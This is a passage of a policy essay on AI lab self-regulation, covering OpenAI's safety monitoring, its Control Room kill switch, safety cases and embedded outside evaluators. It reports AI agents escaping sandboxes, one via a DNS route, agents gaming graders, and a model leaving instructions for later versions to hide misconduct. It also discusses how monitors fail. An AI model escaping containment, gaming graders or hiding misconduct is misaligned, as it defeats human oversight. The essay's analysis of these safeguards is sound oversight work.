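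Boeing's case also shows a weakness in the formula. The crashes cost the company billions of dollars, far more than it could have saved by cutting corners on MCAS. A penalty that follows a disaster doesn't deter managers who don't expect one, so somebody has to find the problem before it causes one.

However, companies also behave well for reasons other than fear of punishment. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and less likely if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or already had a poor record.

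The result about threats can be reconciled with the other cases because it concerns the moment when a facility makes its promise. A company that signs up to escape punishment gets what it wanted by signing, whereas regular inspection continues afterwards. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can supplement ordinary enforcement but can't replace it. Their finding about poor records is also a reason not to rely on voluntary promises from the companies that most need to improve.

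### How well the comparison fits AI

Even some admirers of INPO doubt that other industries can copy it. CISAC's *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* advertised a Stanford talk by Ellis subtitled "Why Does It Work and Why Can't It Be Replicated?" Wolak and Taylor compared the regulation of nuclear power and finance, and argue that only some methods transfer between industries. AI differs from all five cases in important ways.

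AI has fewer leading companies than nuclear power, which should make it easier for them to agree on standards and monitor one another. But King and Lenox point out that government regulation had reduced competition between the power companies, so an engineer from one could inspect another's plant without threatening its business. An engineer from OpenAI could hardly do the same at Anthropic, because the most useful things to inspect would also be the most valuable trade secrets. An AI version of INPO would therefore need its own permanent experts. Having so few companies can also make a government too deferential to them. The FAA was regulating the only American manufacturer of large airliners, and a government that sees its AI companies as essential to national power may be just as reluctant to say no to them.

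AI also changes much faster. INPO's two-year cycle suits reactors that run for decades, but OpenAI released its Astra models only weeks apart. If inspectors focused on individual models, much of their work would soon be out of date. They could still learn a lot from how a company responds to alarms, who can stop a test and whether staff feel able to report bad news, because these practices change more slowly. OpenAI's decision to let its evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June was a failure in these practices. The 737 MAX also shows that inspectors must be told about any important change made after they have formed their opinion.

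The lack of an agreed measure of danger is a bigger obstacle. In Gujarat, a second engineer could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant against a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. There is no comparable unit for a model's tendency to escape its test environment, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently when the test is repeated. Random checks by an independent expert could still establish simpler facts, such as whether a monitor was running, whether the company had kept complete logs and whether its published results matched the original data. AI developers usually invite their own outside testers and sometimes pay them, which is uncomfortably similar to Gujarat's old system.

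Common data would help as well. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required both members and non-members to report the same emissions, and they doubted that such a study would be possible in many other industries. If AI companies reported escapes, unauthorised actions and disabled safeguards in a standard form, researchers could start to check whether the companies with the best frameworks had fewer incidents. At first, the most honest companies would probably look the worst, as Responsible Care's members may have done.

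Nuclear engineers had few meltdowns to learn from, so they learned from emergency shutdowns, worn parts and mistakes caught in time. AI has also had few serious accidents, but companies already have similar warnings, such as the spreadsheet agent's failed attempt to break out in May. INPO passes lessons like these between plants so that companies don't repeat each other's mistakes. It can keep its reports confidential because the NRC inspects the same plants and publishes what it finds. If AI companies copied INPO's confidentiality without a public regulator, outsiders would again have to trust what the companies say about their own safety.

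The timing of these reforms is less encouraging. Thousands of people died at Bhopal before the chemical industry created even a weak programme, and 167 died on Piper Alpha before Britain changed its offshore rules. The hopeful exception is Three Mile Island, which killed nobody at the time but frightened the power companies into giving an outside body real authority over how they ran their plants.

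## Can the companies repair the frameworks themselves?

On 18 August 2026, within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin, OpenAI said the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

Three months later, there was no public sign of a new version. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a few vetted customers and rated it Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. That rating comes from the April 2025 version. By November, OpenAI had changed much of its practice, but it had announced the changes mostly in blog posts.

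### What the old framework missed

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases a model's safeguards on its rating, and requires them during development only if the model reaches Critical. It lists long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards as research topics, separate from the dangers it rates. OpenAI thought these abilities could cause severe harm but didn't yet meet its criteria for being rated.

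The July attack involved hacking, which OpenAI did rate. But it also involved agents working for days without supervision and trying to fool a grader, and these abilities were closer to the research topics.

A rule that depends on a rating also fails when the company misjudges the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model that escaped could do, and so hadn't monitored it.

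OpenAI had partly recognized the danger. In May 2026, it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complied with new laws in California and the EU, while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new document lists loss of control among the risks and defines it to include models "evading the controls of a model developer or user". Two months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents evaded such controls.

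### Monitoring and its price

OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whether or not it plans to release them. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how the monitoring works. Probes check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. Other models then review the first model's reasoning and tool use, and AI investigators can read the full transcript to decide whether a person needs to step in. OpenAI wants alerts to arrive within 30 minutes of the worrying behaviour.

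The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring takes 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, but OpenAI hasn't said how much of its total computing those models account for. If they used a tenth of the total, monitoring would add only 2% to the company's overall use. A rival that skipped it might therefore free up much less than a fifth of its computing power.

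When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. That's encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it ran the test, so the incident of 20 September was a fairer test.

### The run that didn't stop

The September agent was training on search tasks in a sandbox. It tried and failed to contact a search engine directly, then reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the service that turns website names into internet addresses. This worked because OpenAI had not filtered DNS traffic properly.

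According to Infobae's *OpenAI creó un sistema para frenar a sus modelos de IA* (2026), the chatbot's first answer arrived at 9:50. The monitor raised its most urgent alert at 10:02, and a person acknowledged it at 10:05. The run continued until somebody stopped it by hand at 12:34.

The run should have stopped automatically. OpenAI admitted in a statement quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* that when it didn't, there was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

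On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every job gets an ID number. Each time a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the number is still authorised. A person or a monitor can cancel the number, and the job then gets no more output from the model. The researchers' own code may keep running, but the stop doesn't depend on it. The design is sensible because research code varies from team to team and changes constantly, while the software that runs the models is much more uniform.

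The software stores authorisations briefly to handle the volume of requests, so a cancelled job can continue for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI hopes to cut this delay to zero. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests from frontier research jobs until it works again.

The 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the order. If Control Room had existed in September, and the person who acknowledged the alert had stopped the job at once, the incident would have lasted about 16 minutes instead of 164. But if that person had spent two hours deciding, the new system would have made little difference. OpenAI says the system now pauses a run automatically when a monitor detects that a model has reached the live internet, so nobody has to make that decision.

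CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or responded to a false alarm. Control Room also can't undo what an agent has already done. If an agent has planted a malicious program on another company's server, the program may keep running without any more output from the model.

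### Different protections at different stages

On 18 November, OpenAI explained how these measures fit together as four layers of protection: alignment, security and sandboxing, safeguards that block particular actions, and monitoring and response. How much it relies on each layer changes as a model moves from research to release.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
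|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxes with no live internet during frontier training | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | More of the internet, Slack, code and internal systems | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment and system-level controls |

A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. This is a real change to the old if-then commitment, which focused on release. It also gives OpenAI a reason to examine a model again when an employee wants to connect it to the company's own code, long before a customer sees it.

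During research, OpenAI uses sandboxes with limited privileges, virtual machines that separate the work from the underlying computer, and barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape or contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach. OpenAI admits that more capable models might still get past these defenses.

Internal deployment is harder to protect because employees want the model to do useful work, and an agent that fixes the company's software needs access to that software. OpenAI says it watches particularly for agents that bypass restrictions or send sensitive data where they shouldn't. At this stage, safety depends more on alignment, even though it's the layer OpenAI understands least.

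Anthropic has also added outside reviews of its risk reports to its framework, and Google DeepMind has added rules for internal deployment. But *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, shows that both companies' 2025 frameworks left the important approvals inside the company. Google DeepMind gave them to its own safety councils, and Anthropic referred high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board.

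In its 2025 policy, Anthropic also promised to write an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Engineers in other industries would call this a safety case.

### How a safety case works

British offshore operators have had to write safety cases since the Piper Alpha disaster. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses safety cases for frontier AI, which have to show that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, so a company would have to explain why a model is safe to train as well as to release.

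In a safety case for a lift, the claim is that the cabin won't fall. The argument is that it hangs from several cables, any one of which could hold it. The evidence is a set of load tests. A defeater is a fact that would break the argument even if all the evidence were true, such as the cables having come from the same faulty batch. A company making a good safety case searches for defeaters and either answers them or withdraws the claim.

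A safety case has to explain why test results show that the system is safe, so a list of results isn't enough. Writing out the explanation makes any weak step easier to find.

### A small case for continuing a training run

OpenAI published guidelines for such cases on 28 September, eight days after the DNS incident. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main safeguards, which fall under alignment, containment and monitoring. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

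They are enough to build a small safety case. Suppose a company wants to continue a training run for two more weeks. Its main claim is that the run won't cause serious harm outside the training environment.

| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The model rarely tries to cheat or escape | AI and human reviews of the training data; graders that penalise cheating; limits on how often the model may recognise a test | The model behaves well only when it suspects a test |
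| Containment | If it tries to escape, it can't | Attacks on the sandbox, the network and every connected service by recent versions of the model | Nobody has found the flaw that the model will use |
| Monitoring | If it escapes, staff will stop it before it does serious harm | Tests showing that monitors catch most bad actions; urgent alerts; automatic pauses | The model hides its intentions, or the pause fails |

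Some of the guidelines protect the evidence. OpenAI recommends storing transcripts where nobody can edit them, so that an agent can't erase the record of what it did. It also recommends that automated graders never see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader punished a model for writing "I will cheat", the model might learn to stop writing it and cheat anyway.

The argument that connects the branches is that serious harm requires all three to fail. Let a be the chance that the model tries to escape during the run, c the chance that containment fails if it tries, and r the chance that monitoring and response then fail to prevent serious harm. The chance of serious harm is:

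a × c × r

With invented values of a = 0.5, c = 0.02 and r = 0.1, the result is 0.001, or one in a thousand. The company may decide this is low enough to continue.

### One hole in the network

Suppose the network has a DNS fault that nobody has noticed and the model can find it. The containment claim is then false, however many tests the company has passed. In the formula, c becomes 1 and the chance of serious harm rises to 0.05. The written safety case hasn't changed, so the managers who approve it still believe the risk is fifty times lower.

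All of the risk reduction now has to come from the other two branches, monitoring and alignment. To get back to one in a thousand through monitoring alone, the company would have to reduce r from one in ten to one in 500. Through alignment alone, it would have to reduce the chance of an escape attempt from one in two to one in a hundred.

In September, alignment did little to restrain the agent, which had already tried one forbidden route before it found another. On 29 October, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. But OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't fully follow the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

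Monitoring worked rather better, detecting the escape in 12 minutes, but the automatic pause failed. The incident caused no harm partly because the agent was only trying to get answers from a chatbot. OpenAI can't rely on that in a safety case unless it can show that the next agent's goal will be as harmless.

The multiplication also assumes that the safeguards are more independent than they are likely to be. The July agents often described their cheating openly in their written reasoning, which made it easier to detect. If a model learned to leave this out, both alignment and monitoring would be weakened together. OpenAI tests how easily monitors can detect a model's bad behaviour, and those tests need to be part of the safety case too.

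After the September incident, OpenAI blocked the DNS route at two separate layers, so one mistake won't reopen it. But the company also has to consider the flaws it hasn't found. If a network has ten exploitable flaws and a testing team has a 90% chance of finding each, there is about a 65% chance that the team will miss at least one.

### What the assurance engineers doubt

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases, so their doubts about using them for AI deserve attention. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes how engineers assess critical systems such as aircraft flight controls. They study the system's surroundings, list the hazards, set safety requirements, check that these cover the hazards, and then verify that the finished system meets the requirements.

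They say no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure at the last of these steps. Engineers built what the requirements described, but the requirements had omitted a danger. They cite the 737 MAX crashes, where the designers hadn't dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. An AI company could likewise pass every test in its safety case and still have an accident if nobody had listed DNS as a way out.

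AI systems are harder to verify because nobody understands in detail how a trained model works, and their hazards are harder to list because developers often don't know where customers will use them. Aircraft designers also have to show that no single fault can cause a catastrophe. Bloomfield and Rushby worry that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than ordinary software methods can provide.

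They do offer a way to work with a component that nobody fully understands. Engineers can put a simpler and more reliable guard around it. For example, operators can keep a nuclear reactor within safe limits using a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow, without tracking every particle.

In their paper, presented in November 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of such methods in the company and national frameworks they examined. Companies mostly tested the model and then adjusted it, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". OpenAI's recent repairs answer part of this criticism. A ban on live internet access is a simple limit that engineers can check from outside the model, and Control Room can enforce a stop without relying on the model to comply. But OpenAI still uses AI models to monitor other models for suspicious behaviour, and it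 can't verify those monitors as it would a pressure gauge.

Bloomfield and Rushby also warn against defining the system too narrowly. The system includes people, so a safety case for the September run would have needed to cover who received the alert, what that person had authority to do, and what would happen if the automatic stop failed.

OpenAI accepts that it has a long way to go. In its September guidelines, it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that AI's growing complexity makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Yet by November, it required an approved safety case for every research job that involved agents. Its safety cases may have improved very quickly, or it may be using the term for something much less demanding. Outsiders would have to read some of these safety cases to know which.

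### Who approves the case

These repairs make another attack like July's less likely, and OpenAI was probably the only organisation that could have made them so quickly. A regulator could have demanded an emergency stop, but it could hardly have built one into OpenAI's research systems within four months. Critics who want to replace the frameworks should still want companies to make repairs like these.

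OpenAI's repairs also extend its assessments to training runs, internal use and its own ability to respond, which were serious gaps in the old approach. But the company still decides how strong the evidence must be. The UK's AI Security Institute acknowledged in October that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, but it wants to help develop best practice rather than impose requirements, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

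OpenAI also judges whether it has met its own standard. Its Safety Advisory Group is made up of OpenAI safety leaders, and senior management can reject their advice. A board committee oversees those decisions. In the November account, OpenAI says only that its judgments at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. An offshore operator has to convince a regulator before it can run a platform, but OpenAI makes the equivalent decision internally. Embedded evaluators could give a second opinion, but they wouldn't automatically get the power to refuse permission.

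Control Room also leaves the power to stop with OpenAI. It makes a decision to stop easier to carry out, and the automatic pause is a valuable protection against hesitation. But OpenAI can change the conditions for a pause or decide when to resume.

Until OpenAI puts the new rules into a published framework, outsiders have to piece them together from blog posts and will find it hard to tell if the company quietly drops one. If the monitoring became too expensive, for example, OpenAI could reduce it without making its product worse, and its customers would probably never notice.

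## What would make outside evaluators independent?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would bring outside evaluators into the company, whether or not its rivals did the same. He wanted them to have "employee-like access" and to check whether the company kept its safety commitments, as Rubio-Licht reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the promise.

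These embedded evaluators could learn things that ordinary outside testers can't, such as whether anyone at the company reads the alerts from its monitors. Most outsiders have tested models through a remote connection, usually shortly before release. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4. That kind of access lets testers learn what a model does when prompted. Embedded evaluators could learn more, but they might depend on the company for nearly all of it.

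### Six questions about independence

An evaluator can be independent in some ways and not in others, so it helps to ask six separate questions:

1. Who chooses the evaluator?
2. Who pays it?
3. What can it see?
4. Whom can it question?
5. What can it publish?
6. Does anyone have to act on its findings?

It matters who chooses and pays evaluators, because most evaluators want more work. In Gujarat, auditors were far more honest when the plants they inspected neither chose nor paid them. AI companies have even more power over their evaluators, because nobody can study an unreleased model without the developer's help. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing that access or facing legal threats.

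*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends several protections used in established kinds of auditing. An evaluator's pay shouldn't depend on what it finds. It should publish its conflicts of interest and do only limited other work for the company. Its staff should have to wait out a cooling-off period before taking a job there. These rules may need adjusting for AI because there are few experts, and many of them own shares in the companies they would examine.

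Charnock, Williams and colleagues, in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), mainly address the other four questions. They want an evaluator to have the same access as an employee who does similar work. If the evaluator asks for more, the company should provide it or explain why not. The evaluator should publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information but not embarrassing findings, and the evaluator would tell readers whether the removals affected its conclusions.

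A named senior employee would have to review the findings, and the company would publish a plan for the recommendations it accepted. Serious problems would go to the board or, as a last resort, to the government. Charnock and colleagues call these measures a starting point.

### The first pilots

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, six months before the two pledges. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

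From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise, separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

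OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the researchers agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could also remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers had no independent right to disclose the removals. They had good access, but readers of the summary couldn't tell whether OpenAI had taken out something important. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers haven't verified this.

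### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies ways of overseeing AI systems, and Goodfire examines what happens inside models as they work.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI will provide | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and some researchers | Four months; only the claims, models and periods agreed in advance |
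| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One training run; a second review, of monitoring, still needs agreement |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and cover enough | Selected models, the tests, their results and some researchers | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
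| Goodfire | Training runs, using tools that analyse a model's internal activity | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen training run. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a much broader survey of misalignment.

Goodfire's work looks more like consulting. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve their models, and that OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down. An assessor still has a conflict of interest if its client may want to buy it, and the auditing rules described above would require it to declare that conflict. It is unclear whether any of the four agreements includes a cooling-off period for the assessors' staff.

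### What Apollo will test

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, or 24 months of work. That is roughly 35 times as much work as METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic, so OpenAI is offering more than a token visit.

The team will look for subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions, for example by weakening the controls on itself or on later models. OpenAI has already found similar behavior in GPT-5.6 Sol, which during training began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misconduct from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

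Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

To test the claim about training, Apollo can read the relevant code and data, and records of the model's reasoning and the rewards it received. It can also question versions of the model saved at different points in training, which could help it find out when a behaviour began. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, says that without such records, nobody outside a company can tell, for example, whether it trained a model specifically to do well on a test of whether it resists being switched off (TecnoAndroid, *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*).

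Good results on the second claim could be misleading if the model recognised that it was being tested, which Apollo and OpenAI have seen in earlier work. Records of real internal use help check for this, but they can establish the third claim only if subversion leaves detectable signs. If the fourth claim is false, records that show no subversion are much weaker evidence.

All four claims are about models. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, although this was the main job Amodei had in mind. An assessor could therefore finish its work without asking why OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to examine how staff review alerts and pass them on, which might have exposed that weakness in advance.

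### Who gets to talk

OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can question, though Apollo can suggest names. Assessors approached by anyone else must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to more people.

Suppose that 200 employees work on training and safety, five of them know that a monitor is faulty, and the assessors can interview 20. If the assessors draw the 20 names at random, they have about a 41% chance of interviewing at least one of the five. If OpenAI chooses the names, it could leave out all five without meaning to hide anything. It might sensibly choose the people who built the monitor, and they might not yet know that it's faulty.

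An assessor who could read internal messages might find a complaint about the monitor without having to know which employee to ask. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read OpenAI employees' Slack messages. She also thinks only two of the four organisations can really talk to employees.

Even if one of the five told Apollo about the monitor, Apollo might not be able to publish what it learned. It can use information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In the example, Apollo would look for the fault in the monitoring records. If the fault had occurred outside the agreed period, Apollo might have no records to check and would have to ask OpenAI to confirm that the monitor had failed. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited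 the conclusions, but readers wouldn't learn about the fault.

Employees can misremember or pass on rumours, so it's reasonable to want more than one person's word. But OpenAI controls most of the evidence that could confirm their accounts.

### Secrets and redactions

OpenAI has a legitimate reason to be careful, because its evaluators will see some of its most valuable research. CNA notes that AI companies worry evaluators' staff could take secrets to rivals. But a company can protect its secrets without choosing its own evaluators. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take out of the building and restricting where they can work next.

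OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion. OpenAI has agreed not to do either just because the information is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its findings. These terms are clearly better than those of the summer pilot.

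They still leave room for disputes over confidentiality. If Apollo found that training had rewarded subversion, for example, the strongest proof might be the reward code, which OpenAI could fairly call a trade secret. Apollo could publish its conclusion and say that the proof was missing, but readers would have to take Apollo's word. It is unclear who would settle the dispute if Apollo thought OpenAI was using confidentiality as an excuse.

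### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack until the company fired him and two other safety researchers. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni, one of the other two, says that outside auditors were still negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access during his last week there.

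The two former employees had watched OpenAI deal with outside evaluators, though they aren't neutral, having just lost their jobs. Mowshowitz says OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing them was that they improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, other employees may now be nervous about speaking openly to evaluators.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for giving each assessor different terms. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI. Different terms make some sense for different jobs, since Goodfire needs deeper access to a model's internal activity than Transluce does. But they make it harder for outsiders to tell when an assessor has accepted inadequate terms.

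Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good partners for valuable work that it didn't have to commission, but he says their access is "nothing like employee level".

OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It's right that there is no agreed standard, but Altman made his promise without one, and METR had already explained in October what it would mean: evaluators would ideally have the same access as an employee studying similar questions, including to the training code.

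Apollo also says a truly independent assessment needs employee-level access, and calls the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. OpenAI allowed Apollo to describe the arrangement's limits publicly, so outsiders can at least judge how far it falls short.

### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic made its pledge first, but TecnoAndroid reports that OpenAI seems to have been the first to act on the idea. Anthropic deserves credit for METR's pilot in March, although it was short and came before the pledge.

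Since September, Anthropic has worked with Accenture, a large consulting firm, to create a full-service evaluation practice, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites this as an example of evaluation that the developer commissions and pays for. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it might be reluctant to publish findings that would deter those businesses from using a leading developer's models.

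An ordinary consulting arrangement could still produce honest work, and a large firm may be able to supply more evaluators than a small non-profit. But the arrangement fulfils Amodei's pledge only if the evaluators can choose what to examine and report what they find. Kalkar and colleagues say that tensions over publication already threaten the independence of the embedded evaluations that Anthropic and OpenAI promised.

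### California's approved evaluators

A government can take at least part of the choice of evaluator away from the company. In September, California passed SB 813, which creates a system for approving independent verification organisations, expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets stated requirements. Organisations that want to do this work need approval by 2028, and to get it they must show a state agency that they have expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion measure, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

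Neither approval nor registration gives an evaluator access to a model. SB 813 doesn't require developers to have their models evaluated, so a company can ignore the approved organisations or choose the one it expects to be most lenient. The system would be more useful if another law, an insurer or a large customer required an evaluation by an approved organisation.

Kalkar and colleagues argue more broadly that legislators have designed these organisations mainly to check a few frontier developers for catastrophic risks, although a model's dangers also depend on how people use it. An employer might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the screening might need an independent check. The employer can rarely test the system properly, because the developer keeps the necessary information. The gap Kalkar and colleagues describe is real, although they work for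 organisations involved in AI evaluation and so have an interest in a larger market.

They also want every finding to apply only to the version and setting the evaluator tested. This would stop a company from advertising one successful evaluation as proof that all its products are safe.

### An industry referee

In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different arrangement, in which an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) would set standards and test advanced models. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test models before release, according to a CNN report cited by Rubio-Licht. The talks had started before that month's public alarm about AI.

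FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The firms fund it, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. FINRA can demand documents and testimony from its members, fine them and expel them. An AI body with the same powers could send OpenAI an evaluator the company had neither chosen nor approved, and no single company could dismiss that evaluator over a harsh report.

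FINRA is only a partial model for an AI body, though. It oversees thousands of firms, while an AI body might depend on five or six very large ones for most of its money and expertise. Those companies could agree on easy tests, or on tests that smaller rivals couldn't afford. American law also generally requires brokers to belong to FINRA, so they usually can't leave over a decision they dislike. If membership of the AI body were voluntary, a company that failed a test could resign and release its model anyway.

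Elon Musk suggested in September that leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models before release. Rivals would have little reason to be lenient but good reason to exaggerate problems or learn each other's secrets. A permanent staff working for a common body would avoid some of these conflicts of interest.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary. A company could apparently choose its own auditor, and would break no law by ignoring the auditor's advice.

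ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has connected its November agreements to the accord, in which the company says it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". Mowshowitz thinks the agreements may well satisfy that commitment, but it bothers him that OpenAI cited the accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. If the accord becomes the measure of success, OpenAI can succeed without giving any evaluator employee-level access.

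The White House and some leading companies also released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an October article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) describes it as a voluntary path towards a standard for self-regulation. It is unclear whether the companies meant the commitment to implement the accord or to stand separately. Since both are voluntary, neither gives an evaluator a legal right to enter a company.

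### How the arrangements compare

In the table, "strong" means the company doesn't control the answer to the question, "partial" means it gives up some control, and "weak" means it keeps control or the evaluator has no right at all. "Open" means the known terms don't settle the matter. The scores are judgments, and those for the Hassabis proposal are based on the new body having FINRA's powers, which is far from certain.

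| Arrangement | Choice | Payment | Access | Staff | Publication | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues' proposal | Open | Open | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| METR and Redwood's summer pilot | Weak | Open | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| OpenAI's four agreements | Weak | Open | Partial | Weak | Partial | Weak |
| Anthropic's practice with Accenture | Weak | Weak | Open | Open | Open | Open |
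| California's approved organisations | Partial | Open | Weak | Weak | Open | Weak |
| Hassabis's body, with FINRA's powers | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| White House Accord | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Weak |

OpenAI and Anthropic could fill in many of the open entries by publishing their contracts with evaluators, leaving out the technical secrets. They would lose little by doing so, and the contracts would show who pays, who settles disputes and when an evaluator can take a job with its client.

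The duty to act is much harder to arrange voluntarily. Suppose Apollo discovers in its second month that OpenAI's training rewards subversion. It can warn OpenAI at once, but OpenAI decides whether to change the training. At its recent pace, OpenAI could release another model before Apollo's four months are over. In the deterrence formula, Apollo raises the chance of catching the problem (q), but the penalty (F) has to come from somewhere else.

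Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools. She wants agreed ways of measuring safety, a route for reporting failed checks to people outside the company, and a requirement that companies fix the problems evaluators find.

There is a case for keeping evaluators out of the final decision. Employees may speak more freely to someone who can't stop their project, and an evaluator who approves a release may later want to defend that decision. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, for example, can't close a plant, but it works alongside a regulator that can.

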